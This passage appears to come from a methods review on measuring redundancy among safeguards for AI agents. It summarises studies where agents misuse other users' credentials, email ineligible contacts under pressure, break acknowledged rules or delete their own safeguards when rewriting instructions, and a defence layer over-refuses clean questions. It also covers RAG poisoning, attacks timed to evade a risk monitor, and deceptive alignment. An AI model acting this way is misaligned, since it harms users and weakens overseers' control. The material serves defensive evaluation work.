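An interaction can also come from how the outcome is scored. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a test of a system that answers questions about UK building rules, with documents containing false information planted in its library. The retrieval layer drops text from documents that aren't on an approved list. The generation layer checks each answer against the sources cited and withholds answers it can't confirm. A third layer checks the system's graph of facts against a table of trusted values.

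He ran all eight combinations on 72 poisoned questions, three times each. These are the results for the retrieval and generation layers:

| Layers active | Correct answers | Refusals | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 42.1% | 0% | 15.7% |
| Retrieval | 85.6% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Both | 19.4% | 76.9% | 0% |

The retrieval layer raises the share of correct answers by 43.5 points alone but by only 14.8 points when the generation layer is also on, an interaction of 28.7 points. The gain shrinks by about two thirds because the generation layer refuses about three quarters of the questions, and He counts a refusal as a wrong answer. These refusals make accuracy much worse and leave the retrieval layer little room to raise it, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the generation layer does part of the retrieval layer's work.

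The share of successful attacks is a better measure of overlapping protection. The retrieval layer lowers that share by 13.4 percentage points on its own and by 4.6 when added to the generation layer, so the two layers still overlap somewhat in percentage points. The ratios show no sign of shared failures. Out of 216 answers in each condition, 34 attacks succeeded with neither layer, 5 with retrieval alone, 10 with generation alone and none with both. If the layers missed attacks independently, about 1.5 attacks would be expected to succeed with both, so finding none is unsurprising.

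The generation layer is a poor backup because it blocks attacks mostly by refusing to answer. On clean questions, which the attack had not touched, it lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 15.4%. He concludes that researchers should report refusals and accuracy on clean questions alongside any attack success rate.

The graph layer is an example of a safeguard with no measurable effect in a factorial experiment. It changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +2.8 points in all four contexts, while the undefended system's accuracy ranged from 38.9% to 47.2% across its three repeats. Redundancy doesn't explain this result, because the layer made no measurable difference even when used alone. He explains that the planted documents made claims about where a rule applies, whereas this layer checks for contradictions with a table of values. It therefore had hardly any cases to act on, and a different attack could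 give a different result.

### Claims of redundancy from small or incomplete designs

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm whose AI agent emails quarterly updates to clients. Only 14 of the 415 contacts on file were eligible to receive them, and a manager kept pressing the agent to reach more people. The study tested four controls: a written statement of the task's purpose, limits on which contacts the agent could look up, a check before each email, and a log. Only the first three could prevent harm, because the log just records what happens.

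| Controls active | Runs in which the agent emailed ineligible people |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13 of 15 |
| Pre-send check and log | 0 of 15 |
| Purpose, pre-send check and log | 0 of 15 |
| All four | 0 of 15 |

Voroshilov concludes that each of the three preventive controls is sufficient by itself, and calls this redundancy. The design supports that conclusion only for the pre-send check, which worked without the lookup limits and the statement of purpose. No arm had the lookup limits as its only preventive control, so their effect alone is unknown.

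There is some evidence on the statement of purpose from an earlier part of the study. When the agent's instructions stated the purpose and no other control was active, it still emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs under the same pressure. That is a large improvement on 13 but not sufficiency. (The full framework repeats the purpose at every turn, which may work better than stating it once.)

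The study also has few runs. A control with no failures in 15 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 18%, by the 95% upper bound from the previous section. The three protected arms could differ substantially without the difference appearing in the results. The large effect of having some protection is well supported for this scenario, but Voroshilov tested the controls on only one model and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice.

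Repeating the same cases many times doesn't make up for a small sample. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that reads a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists the official hazard statements. Three models read the page separately, and the system keeps each statement that a majority of them report. A designer needs to know whether this voting is more reliable than using the best model alone.

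They tested nine substances ten times with each model. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87 runs, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90. The vote failed in 1 of 90. It clearly protected against the weakest model's failures, but nothing suggests that it did better than the best model.

The runs were far from independent. Qwen's 30 failures came from failing all ten runs on three substances, and Gemini's seven all came from one substance. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the estimated failure rate was between 0.4% and 34% for GPT-5-mini alone. For the vote, it was between 0.4% and 32%, or between 12% and 40% if a single failed run counted as failing the substance. These ranges overlap so much that a test on nine substances cannot distinguish the three redundant models from the best single one. The ranges reflect different prior assumptions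 and leave out sampling error, so the full uncertainty is wider.

Tunctürk and colleagues also modelled shared failures and mistakes in the vote itself. If the other two models fail on every request where the best model fails, the vote cannot be more reliable than the best model. If the component that counts the votes fails on 5% of requests, the system loses most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model. A team that adds redundant safeguards should also test the component that combines their verdicts, because every final verdict depends on it.

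### Safeguards with no backup

In some systems, removing any one safeguard greatly increases harm. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, built a defence called LoopHarness for agents that work unattended over many rounds. Its five components check new tasks, protect the agent's memory, review outcomes, keep a running risk score, and limit what the agent may do. The researchers built five families of attack, each aimed at one component, and ran 200 episodes of each family.

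With all five components active, no attack family succeeded in more than 0.5% of episodes. Removing the component that a family targeted raised that family's success rate by 96.0 to 97.5 percentage points. These differences are too large to be noise, so none of the other components was a backup against that family.

This result is less surprising because Wu and colleagues designed most of the attacks so that a violation would be visible only in records that the targeted component keeps or checks. The experiment shows that each component does the job it was built for, but it can't show how often real attackers would find these gaps. The researchers also used only one random seed and one assignment of models to roles.

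Removing the task check raised overall attack success from 0.1% to 19.6%. That average alone would have hidden that success rose to 97.5% in one family of attacks and didn't change in the other four. The task check had nothing to catch in those four families, so their null results don't show that another component was stopping the attacks in its place.

In one attack, the attacker first does something that raises the risk score, waits a few rounds for suspicion to fade, and then attempts a restricted action. LoopHarness stops this because the score doesn't fall, and the governor, which limits the agent, blocks the action while the score is high. Wu and colleagues had predicted that the attack's success rate would stay at zero without the governor, but removing either the governor or the risk score raised it to 97%.

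With all five components off, the success rate was also 97%. So the risk score prevents 97 points of harm when the governor is on and none when it is off, an interaction of about −97 points. The two components are the opposite of redundant, because each would look useless if a team tested it alone, whereas redundant safeguards look useless if a team only removes them one at a time.

### When there are too many combinations

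Ten safeguards have 1,024 on-or-off combinations, so a full factorial design with 200 runs per combination would take 204,800 runs. Designs with fewer runs provide less information.

The simplest design is to test each safeguard alone and to remove each one from the full system. Together with the full system and the undefended one, that makes 22 conditions for ten safeguards, or 4,400 runs. A large effect alone and a small effect on removal suggest that something else in the system has the same effect as the safeguard. A small effect alone and a large effect on removal suggest that the safeguard depends on another one. The design doesn't identify the other component in either case.

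To find the backup, the team can remove safeguards in pairs and compare the results with those of the single removals. In the example, removing A adds 1 point of harm, removing B adds 1 point, and removing both adds 19. The 17 points beyond the sum of the single removals are the interaction. Ten safeguards have 45 pairs, but the team can start with those that respond to the same attacks. Removing pairs also gives a first estimate of how many failures the system can withstand, which helps the team decide what to keep.

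Removing safeguards in pairs can miss redundancy. If three safeguards are each enough to prevent the harm, removing any two leaves the third, and harm doesn't rise. Voroshilov claims that this is true of the asset manager's three preventive controls. Testing each safeguard on its own would reveal such a case, so it makes sense to use both designs.

A fractional factorial design tests only a carefully chosen subset of the possible safeguard combinations. With five safeguards, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate every main effect and every pairwise interaction, as long as there are no interactions among three or more safeguards. Smaller fractions can make pairwise interactions indistinguishable from main effects, so they are a poor choice for studying redundancy, which is an interaction.

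Logs may make some of these runs unnecessary. If every safeguard records a verdict on every attack, including attacks that another safeguard has already blocked, the team can count how often their catches overlap. In the invented example, 40 of the 200 undefended runs are harmful. If the safeguards act as simple filters on these runs, the counts are:

| | B would catch it | B would miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
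| A would catch it | 34 | 2 |
| A would miss it | 2 | 2 |

B misses only two of the attacks that A stops, so removing A raises harmful runs from 2 to 4, as in the ablation. The table also shows directly that 2 of the 4 attacks A misses get past B as well. Both safeguards judge the same attacks, so differences between separate sets of runs add no noise.

Ordinary logs often lack the data to fill in this table, because many systems stop at the first block and the attack never reaches the later safeguards. In Voroshilov's full system, the pre-send check never blocked anything, because the lookup limits had already kept ineligible contacts out. When Voroshilov removed the lookup limits and the statement of purpose, the same check blocked 2 to 12 attempts in every run. The team therefore has to run B on the blocked attacks in the background, without acting on its verdicts.

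Even a complete log records only what B would have decided about the original attack. An agent may try something else after being blocked, as Voroshilov's agents did, so B's verdict may not determine the outcome. A modest number of runs with A actually removed can show whether the log predicts the outcome.

### Why one averaged number can hide redundancy

Some analyses reduce a factorial experiment to one score for each component, usually a Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. A safeguard's Shapley value is how much it reduces harm when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the safeguards one at a time.

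Two safeguards have two orders. A reduces harm by 18 points if it comes first and by 1 point if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 9.5. B's value is the same. The two add up to 19 points, the whole reduction from 20% to 1%, and this is the method's main attraction. But very different agents can have the same values:

| | A and B overlap | A and B work separately | A and B need each other |
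| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A alone | 2% | 10.5% | 20% |
| B alone | 2% | 10.5% | 20% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Shapley value of A | 9.5 points | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Extra harm if A is removed | 1 point | 9.5 points | 19 points |

A's Shapley value is 9.5 points in all three agents, but removing A adds between 1 and 19 points of harm, depending on the agent. The Shapley value averages A's effect with B off and its effect with B on, so it doesn't measure redundancy, which is a difference between those two effects.

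The same thing happens with real data. On AgentLeak, A-Guard's Shapley value is 6.5 points. When Kachuee and colleagues removed A-Guard from the full system, the leak rate stayed at 5.0%, but A-Guard prevents 12.9 points of leaks when the other layers are off. A reader who saw only the Shapley value would wrongly expect leaks to rise after the removal, and would underestimate how well A-Guard can replace the other layers.

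Removing one safeguard also changes the values of the others. In the overlapping agent, B's value is 9.5 points while A is present and 18 points after A is removed. A team that used the original values to decide what to remove next would underestimate B by almost half.

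## Deciding whether to keep a redundant safeguard

Removing a redundant safeguard does little harm as long as its backup works. Whether to keep it depends on how often the backup fails, how much harm follows when it does, and what drawbacks the safeguard has while the backup is working.

### Depth

Depth is the smallest number of further safeguards whose failure would push harm above a set threshold. Let T be the set of active safeguards, h(T) the harm rate with that set active, and τ the threshold. Then

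depth(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > τ }

To work this out, a team lists every combination of safeguards it can reach by switching some off, selects those with a harm rate above τ, and finds which of those requires the fewest removals.

With a threshold of 5%, safeguards A and B have a depth of 2, because either one alone holds harm to 2% and losing both raises it to 20%. Removing A cuts the depth to 1, although the harm rate only rises from 1% to 2%. With a threshold of 1.5%, the depth is 1 even with both safeguards in place, because losing either one raises harm above the threshold. So a team has to set the threshold before it can determine the depth.

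The idea of depth comes from fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of component failures. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines minimal cut sets as the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the accident. Depth is the number of failures in the smallest of these sets, so a system with a depth of one has a single point of failure.

Having many safeguards doesn't guarantee depth. LoopHarness has five components, but removing one particular component let a whole family of attacks through, so its depth against that family is 1. MAS-Guard's three layers have a depth of 2 on AgentLeak if the threshold is a 15% leak rate, because the leak rate exceeds that only when A-Guard and the semantic checks are both off.

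### Deleting safeguards one at a time

Some AI agents improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. An acceptance rule compares the old and new versions on a batch of tasks and keeps the new one if it scores better. A study by So and colleagues examined how this process affects safeguards written into the instructions.

They used two simulated environments. In AppWorld, an agent works with other people's apps and keeps notes of login credentials. In the harm tasks, the note for the app it needs contains a different user's working password, and using it counts as harm. Four safeguards guard against this:

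- an owner label on every note
- a credential match, which allows a noted password only if it is the requester's own
- an account check after each login
- a general rule never to act on another person's account

In OpsSim, the agent clears old cache and lock entries. A shortcut suggested in the notes would also delete an entry still in use. The four safeguards limit the scope of deletions, require the agent to ask the owner first, restrict admin rights, and require a dry run.

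So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 subsets of the four safeguards in each environment. These are some of the AppWorld results for their main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Safeguards active | Runs with credential misuse |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69.2% |
| Account check | 41.7% |
| General rule | 16.7% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% |
| Credential match | 0.8% |
| Owner label | 0% |
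| All four | 0% |

With a threshold of 5%, the owner label and the credential match are each sufficient alone. Losing both leaves a harm rate of 5.8%, just over the threshold, so the full set has a depth of 2. However, the harm measure also counted the lookup that the account check requires. When the researchers excluded that lookup, the account check was sufficient too, and the depth became 3.

So and colleagues then deleted one safeguard at a time and counted the runs in which only the version without it did harm. This happened in 1.6% of runs when the remaining safeguards still kept harm below the threshold, and in 42.2% when they didn't. They call the first kind of deletion, which is nearly invisible, "masked". A batch of 40 tasks contained about four harm tasks, which would reveal a 1.6% effect about 6% of the time.

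The main experiment consisted of 411 loops, most of them eight rounds long. In 393 loops, each round tested whether the acceptance rule would allow the deletion of one randomly chosen safeguard. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the instructions freely.

The simplest rule accepts a new version if it solves more tasks than the old one. In AppWorld, it accepted 48% of deletions. Five of its six loops ended with harm above the threshold, four of them with no safeguards left. Much of this was luck, since the rule would also have accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing.

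The "paired" rule accepts a new version only if that version solves significantly more tasks than the old one, according to a one-sided McNemar test on the tasks that only one version solved. The rule accepted 4% of deletions, and none of its six loops ended above the threshold.

Low power made the paired rule safer because the rule seldom accepted any change. It accepted a real 7.5-point improvement in task success only 8% of the time. The rule required a deletion to show a benefit, so too little data left the safeguard in place, as it also would in a small non-inferiority study.

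The protection therefore weakens as the batches grow. The paired rule accepts a deletion when the following quantity is large enough (about 1.64 for a test at the 5% level):

z = g × √n / σ

Here g is the deletion's gain in task success, n is the batch size and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a task. With a larger n, a smaller gain is enough. To test this, the researchers had some owners in OpsSim never answer, so that the rule to ask the owner would lower task success. When the rule lowered it by 15 points, all six loops with 20-task batches stayed below the harm threshold, and all six with 40-task batches ended above it.

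With 120-task batches, five of six loops ended above the threshold when the safeguard reduced task success by 3 points, and five of six also did when it reduced task success by 8 points. With 40-task batches, the corresponding counts were zero and one. The 120-task result is less certain because those batches drew repeatedly on only 60 tasks per pool, and counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances. But the direction makes sense, because more data made the measurement of task success more precise, and task success does not measure depth.

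### When the lost depth does harm

An operator might later reuse the edited instructions with a cheaper model. So and colleagues tested this with the final versions from AppWorld. They compared only the versions that were still below the harm threshold when run with DeepSeek. With the weaker model Qwen3-30B, versions from rules without a significance test misused credentials in 30% of runs, against 0.4% for versions from the paired rule. The 95% interval for the difference is 16 to 47 percentage points.

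Safeguards that were interchangeable when tested with DeepSeek were not interchangeable with Qwen3-30B, which relied mainly on the owner label. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when it had the label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 runs with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 runs without the label.

Auditing each new version for harm did not prevent this loss. Here are the results for four acceptance rules, with six loops each:

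| The rule accepts a new version if | Loops ending above the threshold | Mean final depth | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It solves more tasks | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It solves more tasks and passes an audit of 120 harm runs | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and harm stays low after removing any one safeguard | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Its gain in solved tasks is significant | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

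An audit measures the harm rate of the new version as it stands. A version with both the owner label and the credential match passes, and so does one with only the credential match. No number of audit runs could show that the second version has less backup protection, because the difference appears only when a safeguard is off.

The one-removal check measures those cases by switching off each remaining safeguard in turn and requiring harm to stay at or below 5% every time. The version with only the credential match fails because removing it leaves no safeguard. If a version passes, all its test results are correct, and its harm with nothing removed is below the threshold, then no single failure can push harm above the threshold, so the version's depth is at least 2.

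The experimental evidence for this is weaker than the logical argument. Each check used 30 runs, and a combination with a true harm rate of 10% would pass about 18% of the time. Four of the six final versions still had a depth of 1. When these loops were paired with the audited ones, depth differed in only one of six pairs, although the one-removal check had kept more safeguards in all six. The two methods used similar numbers of runs.

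An audit that misses redundancy still works when there is none. In a variant of OpsSim with exactly one safeguard against each trap, the same kind of audit rejected all 23 deletions that the simplest rule accepted.

Keeping redundant safeguards can also hurt an agent's performance. When the OpsSim agent had only three steps per ticket, the one-removal check kept every loop below the harm threshold but lowered task success by 35 points compared with the simplest rule. Making only the "ask the owner" rule uneditable also protected every loop and lowered task success by 5 points, but this approach requires a team to know in advance which safeguard it can't do without.

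Counting labelled safeguards can miss other changes in protection. When So and colleagues ran an existing optimiser, GEPA, three times, it left all the credential rules intact, but two of its final versions turned the notes into instructions to log in with the stored passwords. DeepSeek still followed the rules. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one version and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original text.

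A safeguard can also be redundant because the model already does what it requires. In a customer-service benchmark, deleting the rule to confirm before making changes had no effect, because DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes anyway. A team that removed the rule on this evidence would be relying on behavior that its next model might not have.

The study has serious limits. It covers two environments, each with one type of harm and four written safeguards. Because the deletions were planted, it cannot show how often real agents would delete safeguards. The large effects of switching models come from weak models that solve about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose them for this work. With two stronger models, the gap was 2.5 points instead of 30. Of the researchers' 177 registered predictions, 113 held and 49 failed. Of the 14 tests behind the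 main claims, seven held and seven missed. The misses concerned the size of an effect or the strength of a rule, and none reversed a claim.

Depth is also a crude predictor. Across the 11 distinct final versions, its rank correlation with misuse on Qwen3-30B was 0.65, compared with 0.80 for the expected harm after one random safeguard fails. Depth counts the failures a system can withstand, but deciding whether to keep a particular safeguard also requires knowing how likely those failures are and how much harm would follow.

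### The calculation for A and B

Suppose B is down 5% of the time, because of an outage, a faulty update or an attack that gets past it, and A keeps working when B is down. The average harm rates are

with A: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2% = 1.05%

without A: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

Removing A therefore raises the rate of harmful runs by 1.85 percentage points, or 18,500 runs in a million. The increase in the ablation was 1 point because B was working in every run.

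Removing A adds 1 + 17q points, where q is the share of the time that B is down. The 17 is the interaction from the previous section, so the more two safeguards overlap, the more the value of one depends on the reliability of the other. A's Shapley value of 9.5 points would be the right figure only if B were down half the time.

Suppose A costs 1 cent per run in computing and delay, and wrongly blocks 1% of runs at a cost of $5 each. Keeping A then costs an average of 6 cents per run. The last column below divides this by the harm A prevents per run, which gives the price per unit of harm at which keeping A breaks even.

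| Time B is down | Harm with A | Harm without A | Extra harm if A is removed | Keep A if a harmful run costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 points | $6.00 |
| 1% | 1.01% | 2.18% | 1.17 points | $5.13 |
| 5% | 1.05% | 2.90% | 1.85 points | $3.24 |
| 10% | 1.10% | 3.80% | 2.70 points | $2.22 |
| 20% | 1.20% | 5.60% | 4.40 points | $1.36 |

If a harmful run means a misdirected email that takes $4 of someone's time to fix, the team should remove A if B never fails and keep A if B is down 5% of the time. If a harmful run means a leaked customer database, the team should keep A in every row. The exact value of q matters only for harms whose cost is near the break-even price.

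An evaluator can estimate the 5% from outage logs and from how long past faults lasted before someone fixed them. But the decision depends on the share of attacks that arrive while B is down, which could be far higher than the share of time B is down if attackers find out about the outages and time their attacks to match.

The harm rates are uncertain too. With 200 runs per condition, the 95% interval for the 1.85-point effect runs from about −0.4 to +4.1, so even this larger effect is not statistically significant. The team still has to decide, and it can repeat the calculation at both ends of the interval. At the upper end, keeping A breaks even at about $1.50 per harmful run. At the lower end, A prevents no harmful runs and the team should drop it. If the decision changes within the interval, as it does for the $4 email, more runs may be worth their cost.

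A team that uses a non-inferiority margin should apply it to this average as well. With a margin of 1.5 points, removing A would be acceptable if B always worked, but not if B were down 5% of the time.

### The case for removal

Every extra safeguard adds delay and maintenance, and most block some legitimate work. As Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a stack of safeguards misses a harmful action only if every safeguard misses it, but it raises a false alarm if any one of them does. Adding a safeguard therefore can't reduce false alarms, and may add many. Yang tested language models as judges of an agent's proposed actions, and in one round a single judge raised an alarm on 76 of 379 harmless actions. An earlier round recorded only 6 such alarms with the same model version, so the number of false alarms from a safeguard can change even if nobody replaces it.

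In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes removing a check that had become a burden. He develops a software project called Zabriskie with AI coding agents, which tended to acknowledge a written rule and then break it. So he built a gate that required every proposed change to have a permit listing the files it could touch, its risk level and the tests that supported it. Riskier changes also needed recent proof that those tests had passed.

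The gate rejected four changes in about a hundred automated runs, roughly a week of work. All four had failed one of the required tests, and separate jobs that ran the same tests also rejected them. The gate never rejected a change for touching the wrong files or breaking a risk rule.

Whenever someone merged other work into the main branch, the proofs for all unfinished changes expired. The agent then had to rerun the full set of tests, including several minutes of browser tests, and the ordinary jobs repeated them afterwards. In a busy week this could happen five or six times to one change. The time spent on reruns rose with the pace of work, while the gate still caught nothing that other checks missed, and Meiklejohn removed it.

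For the repeated tests, that seems right. The gate ran the same commands as the later jobs, so a fault in a test would have affected both. The gate could have helped only if the later jobs had failed to run.

The evidence about the file limits and risk rules is weaker. No other job backed them up, and no violation came up for them to catch, so they are untested rather than redundant. The agents may also have stayed within their permits because the gate was there. By the rule of three, zero unique catches in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or more if several runs belonged to the same change. Meiklejohn acknowledges the sample is small. He still wants agents to declare the scope and risk of their changes, but thinks his mistake was enforcing this at merge time, when checks are most burdensome.

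He proposes two questions for any gate: does it catch failures that the other checks miss, and does it cost less over its lifetime than the failures it prevents? Both are good questions, but with data from a week in which the other checks all worked, we can answer the first only for similar weeks.

Redundancy can also hide faults. While A is working, a failure of B raises harm by only 1 point, which takes far more runs to notice than the 18-point rise without A. Keeping A could therefore let B stay broken for longer. In this example, that risk doesn't justify removing A, because even if B were always broken, harm with A would be 2%, below the 2.9% without it. Testing B separately at regular intervals is a better remedy.

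### Common causes of failure

The calculation assumed that A keeps working when B fails. A common-cause failure, a single event that disables several safeguards at once, would violate that assumption. An example is a faulty update to a model that both A and B use. Something similar happened in AppWorld, where switching to a weaker model made several written rules less effective together.

Reliability engineers often describe this with a beta factor, β, the probability that whatever disables one safeguard also disables the other. With B down 5% of the time, and ignoring failures of A alone, the harm that A prevents is

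0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 − β) × 18 points

This is 1.85 points if β is 0, 1.40 if it is 0.5, and 0.95 if it is 1. When β is 1, A still prevents a little harm while both safeguards work, but it is useless as a backup.

Redundant programs often fail together. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. The paper also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code from twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five versions gave less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed.

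Yang measured shared failures among safeguards for AI agents, using 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One judge missed 10.5% of them. Adding a second judge with the same miss rate lowered the joint miss rate to 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Adding a set of fixed text-matching rules instead lowered it to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. The rules were a much better backup, even though they missed more on their own (13.4%). Choosing a judge from a different company didn't help much, since those judges shared failures about as strongly as judges from the same company.

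Yang detected no shared failure between the rules and any judge, but no such pair passed an equivalence test for independence after correction for multiple tests. The rules did not cover cloud services, and they missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set about them. In another team's collection, every safeguard missed most cases, and the rules and judges missed many of the same ones. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

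Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same problem for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to give AI systems the intended goals. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that chance is still 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

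They compared seven techniques across seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the cheapest train a model on human feedback, on AI feedback, or on the judgments of a weaker supervisor. These three share five of the seven failure conditions:

- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it has the intended goals.
- Narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
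- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, while representation engineering directly changes a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai judge that each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but that both remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

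The comparison rests on argument and earlier literature, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It identifies conditions in which two techniques could fail together but doesn't estimate how often they would, so a team can't get a value for β from it. The exercise is still useful to a team deciding about A, which can list the ways B might fail and check whether A would still work in each case. If A would work in most of them, it may be a better backup than a more accurate safeguard that works the same way as B.

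Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change. The team could leave A off and switch it on whenever B fails. If the team notices each failure at once, one safeguard is always working and the harm rate is 2%, which is 0.9 percentage points lower than if A were removed. Since A runs only 5% of the time, it costs an average of 0.3 cents per run, or about 33 cents for each harmful run prevented. Running A all the time would lower the harm rate by another 0.95 percentage points, at $6 for each additional harmful run prevented.

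If a harmful run costs $4, the best choice is to keep A in reserve. But this works only for failures that the team can detect. An outage shows up in the logs, but an attack that B doesn't recognise leaves no sign, so A would stay off while the attack went through.

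## How governance experiments over-read non-significant findings

Governance experiments test rules, sanctions, audits or voting among AI agents. Some trials with human participants raise the same issues, because policymakers rely on the results. A null result can lead readers to dismiss a whole type of safeguard, even though the study tested only one version of it on a few models. This has happened with several experiments from 2026, although the researchers often state this caveat themselves.

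### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a simulated fishery that five AI agents share for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round, and one that runs out of fish and savings drops out permanently. In half of the main runs, the agents could govern themselves by writing laws as short programs and voting on them. Laws that passed could limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member.

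The main outcome was intact survival, meaning the community lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Expelled members don't count as starved. Each arm had 40 runs, with five random seeds for each of eight models.

| Fish supply | Intact survival without self-rule | Intact survival with self-rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abundance | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Duress (just enough for five) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
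| Fatal scarcity (too little for five) | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Rehm concludes that self-rule helps in abundance and that the advantage disappears under fatal scarcity. The first claim is less certain than it sounds. The 22.5-point gain has a 95% interval of about 5 to 40 points and a p-value of 0.035, but the test was one of six planned, and correcting for all six raises the p-value to 0.211. Rehm reports both p-values but states in the abstract, without qualification, that self-rule helps.

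Under fatal scarcity, the interval for the effect runs from about −7 to +13 points, so a gain as large as 22.5 points is unlikely. Rehm is also right that self-rule was not enough to save these communities, since only one in 40 survived intact. But survival was at or near zero, so the result doesn't show that self-rule had no effect. In abundance, self-rule multiplied the odds of survival (successes divided by failures) by about 2.7. The same multiplier under duress would raise survival from 5% to 12.5%, or from two runs in 40 to five, and an experiment of this size would usually miss that increase.

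An all-or-nothing outcome also hides partial improvements. Under duress, communities with self-rule lasted 8.6 rounds on average and the others lasted 7.4. This difference was significant before correction, even though the same number of communities in each group survived intact.

Rehm then tried three changes under fatal scarcity, with 40 runs each. Letting the agents reason longer raised the number of runs with intact survival from 1 to 11 (p = 0.006), and so did giving the community a treasury at the start (p = 0.002). Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised it to 6 (p = 0.062). Rehm writes that one-agent rule "does not solve the problem", and notes that its result was lower than the other two and not significant.

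The interval for the one-agent rule runs from about −1 to +27 points, treating the arms as independent, so the data are compatible with no benefit and with a very large one. The data also don't show that the rule works less well than longer reasoning, since comparing those two arms directly (6 of 40 against 11 of 40) gives a p-value of about 0.27.

When one p-value is below 0.05 and another is above it, readers can easily conclude that one arm succeeded where the other failed. Suppose two arms of equal size do better than the same control arm, one by 2.5 standard errors and the other by 1.5. Their p-values are 0.01 and 0.13, but the first arm is only about one standard error better than the second, and the p-value for that difference is 0.32.

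Rehm gives a good reason to interpret the result for one-agent rule with care. The single ruler passed 3.3 laws per run, compared with 10.6 in the communities that reasoned at length, so this condition tested concentrated power and a low output of laws together. Rehm suggests separating the two by testing a ruler who reasons at length.

### Tests that cannot reach significance

The p-value of 0.062 for one-agent rule was as low as it could go. Rehm used McNemar's test, which pairs the runs in the two arms and ignores pairs with the same outcome. If k pairs differ and the change has no real effect, each pair is equally likely to favour either arm. The chance that all of them favour the same arm is

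2 × (1/2)ᵏ

The reported figures imply that five pairs differed and one-agent rule did better in all five, so p is 2/32, or 0.0625. Rehm couldn't have known in advance how many pairs would differ, but with only five, the test could not have produced a significant result.

Many tests for small samples have a lowest possible p-value of this kind:

| Data | Lowest possible two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
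| 5 pairs that differ | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs that differ | 0.031 |
| 5 runs against 5, compared by rank | 0.0079 |
| 6 runs against 6, compared by rank | 0.0022 |

Correcting for several comparisons can make significance impossible even when the smallest p-value a test can produce is well below 0.05. This happened in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), where a language model designs campaigns to make 80 simulated agents cooperate. The paper compares three regimes. One is unconstrained and picks the campaign expected to raise cooperation most. A second has fixed rules against campaigns that are misleading, based on fear or too intense. The third, full governance, adds a scoring stage that favours milder campaigns.

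The experiment used five seeds for each regime and scored each regime by multiplying cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness. Full governance averaged 0.737 and the unconstrained regime 0.650. All five full-governance runs scored higher than all five unconstrained runs.

The study used a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the ten scores and calculates how often chance would separate the groups at least this well. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, and two of them separate the groups completely, so complete separation gives p = 2/252 = 0.0079, the lowest possible value. The study made 15 comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by 15. This raises the minimum to 0.12, so no effect, however large, could have been significant at the 0.05 level. With six seeds per regime instead of five, the minimum would have been 0.032, which is low enough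 to be significant.

De Curtò and de Zarzà acknowledge that five seeds are too few for the corrected tests, and rely on effect sizes instead. That is reasonable, and reading the corrected results as nulls would be a mistake. But part of the effect comes from how they built the simulation. Its formula gives agents less autonomy as they receive more influence, and full governance cuts every dose of influence by 30%. More seeds would lower the p-value without showing whether real agents would keep more autonomy.

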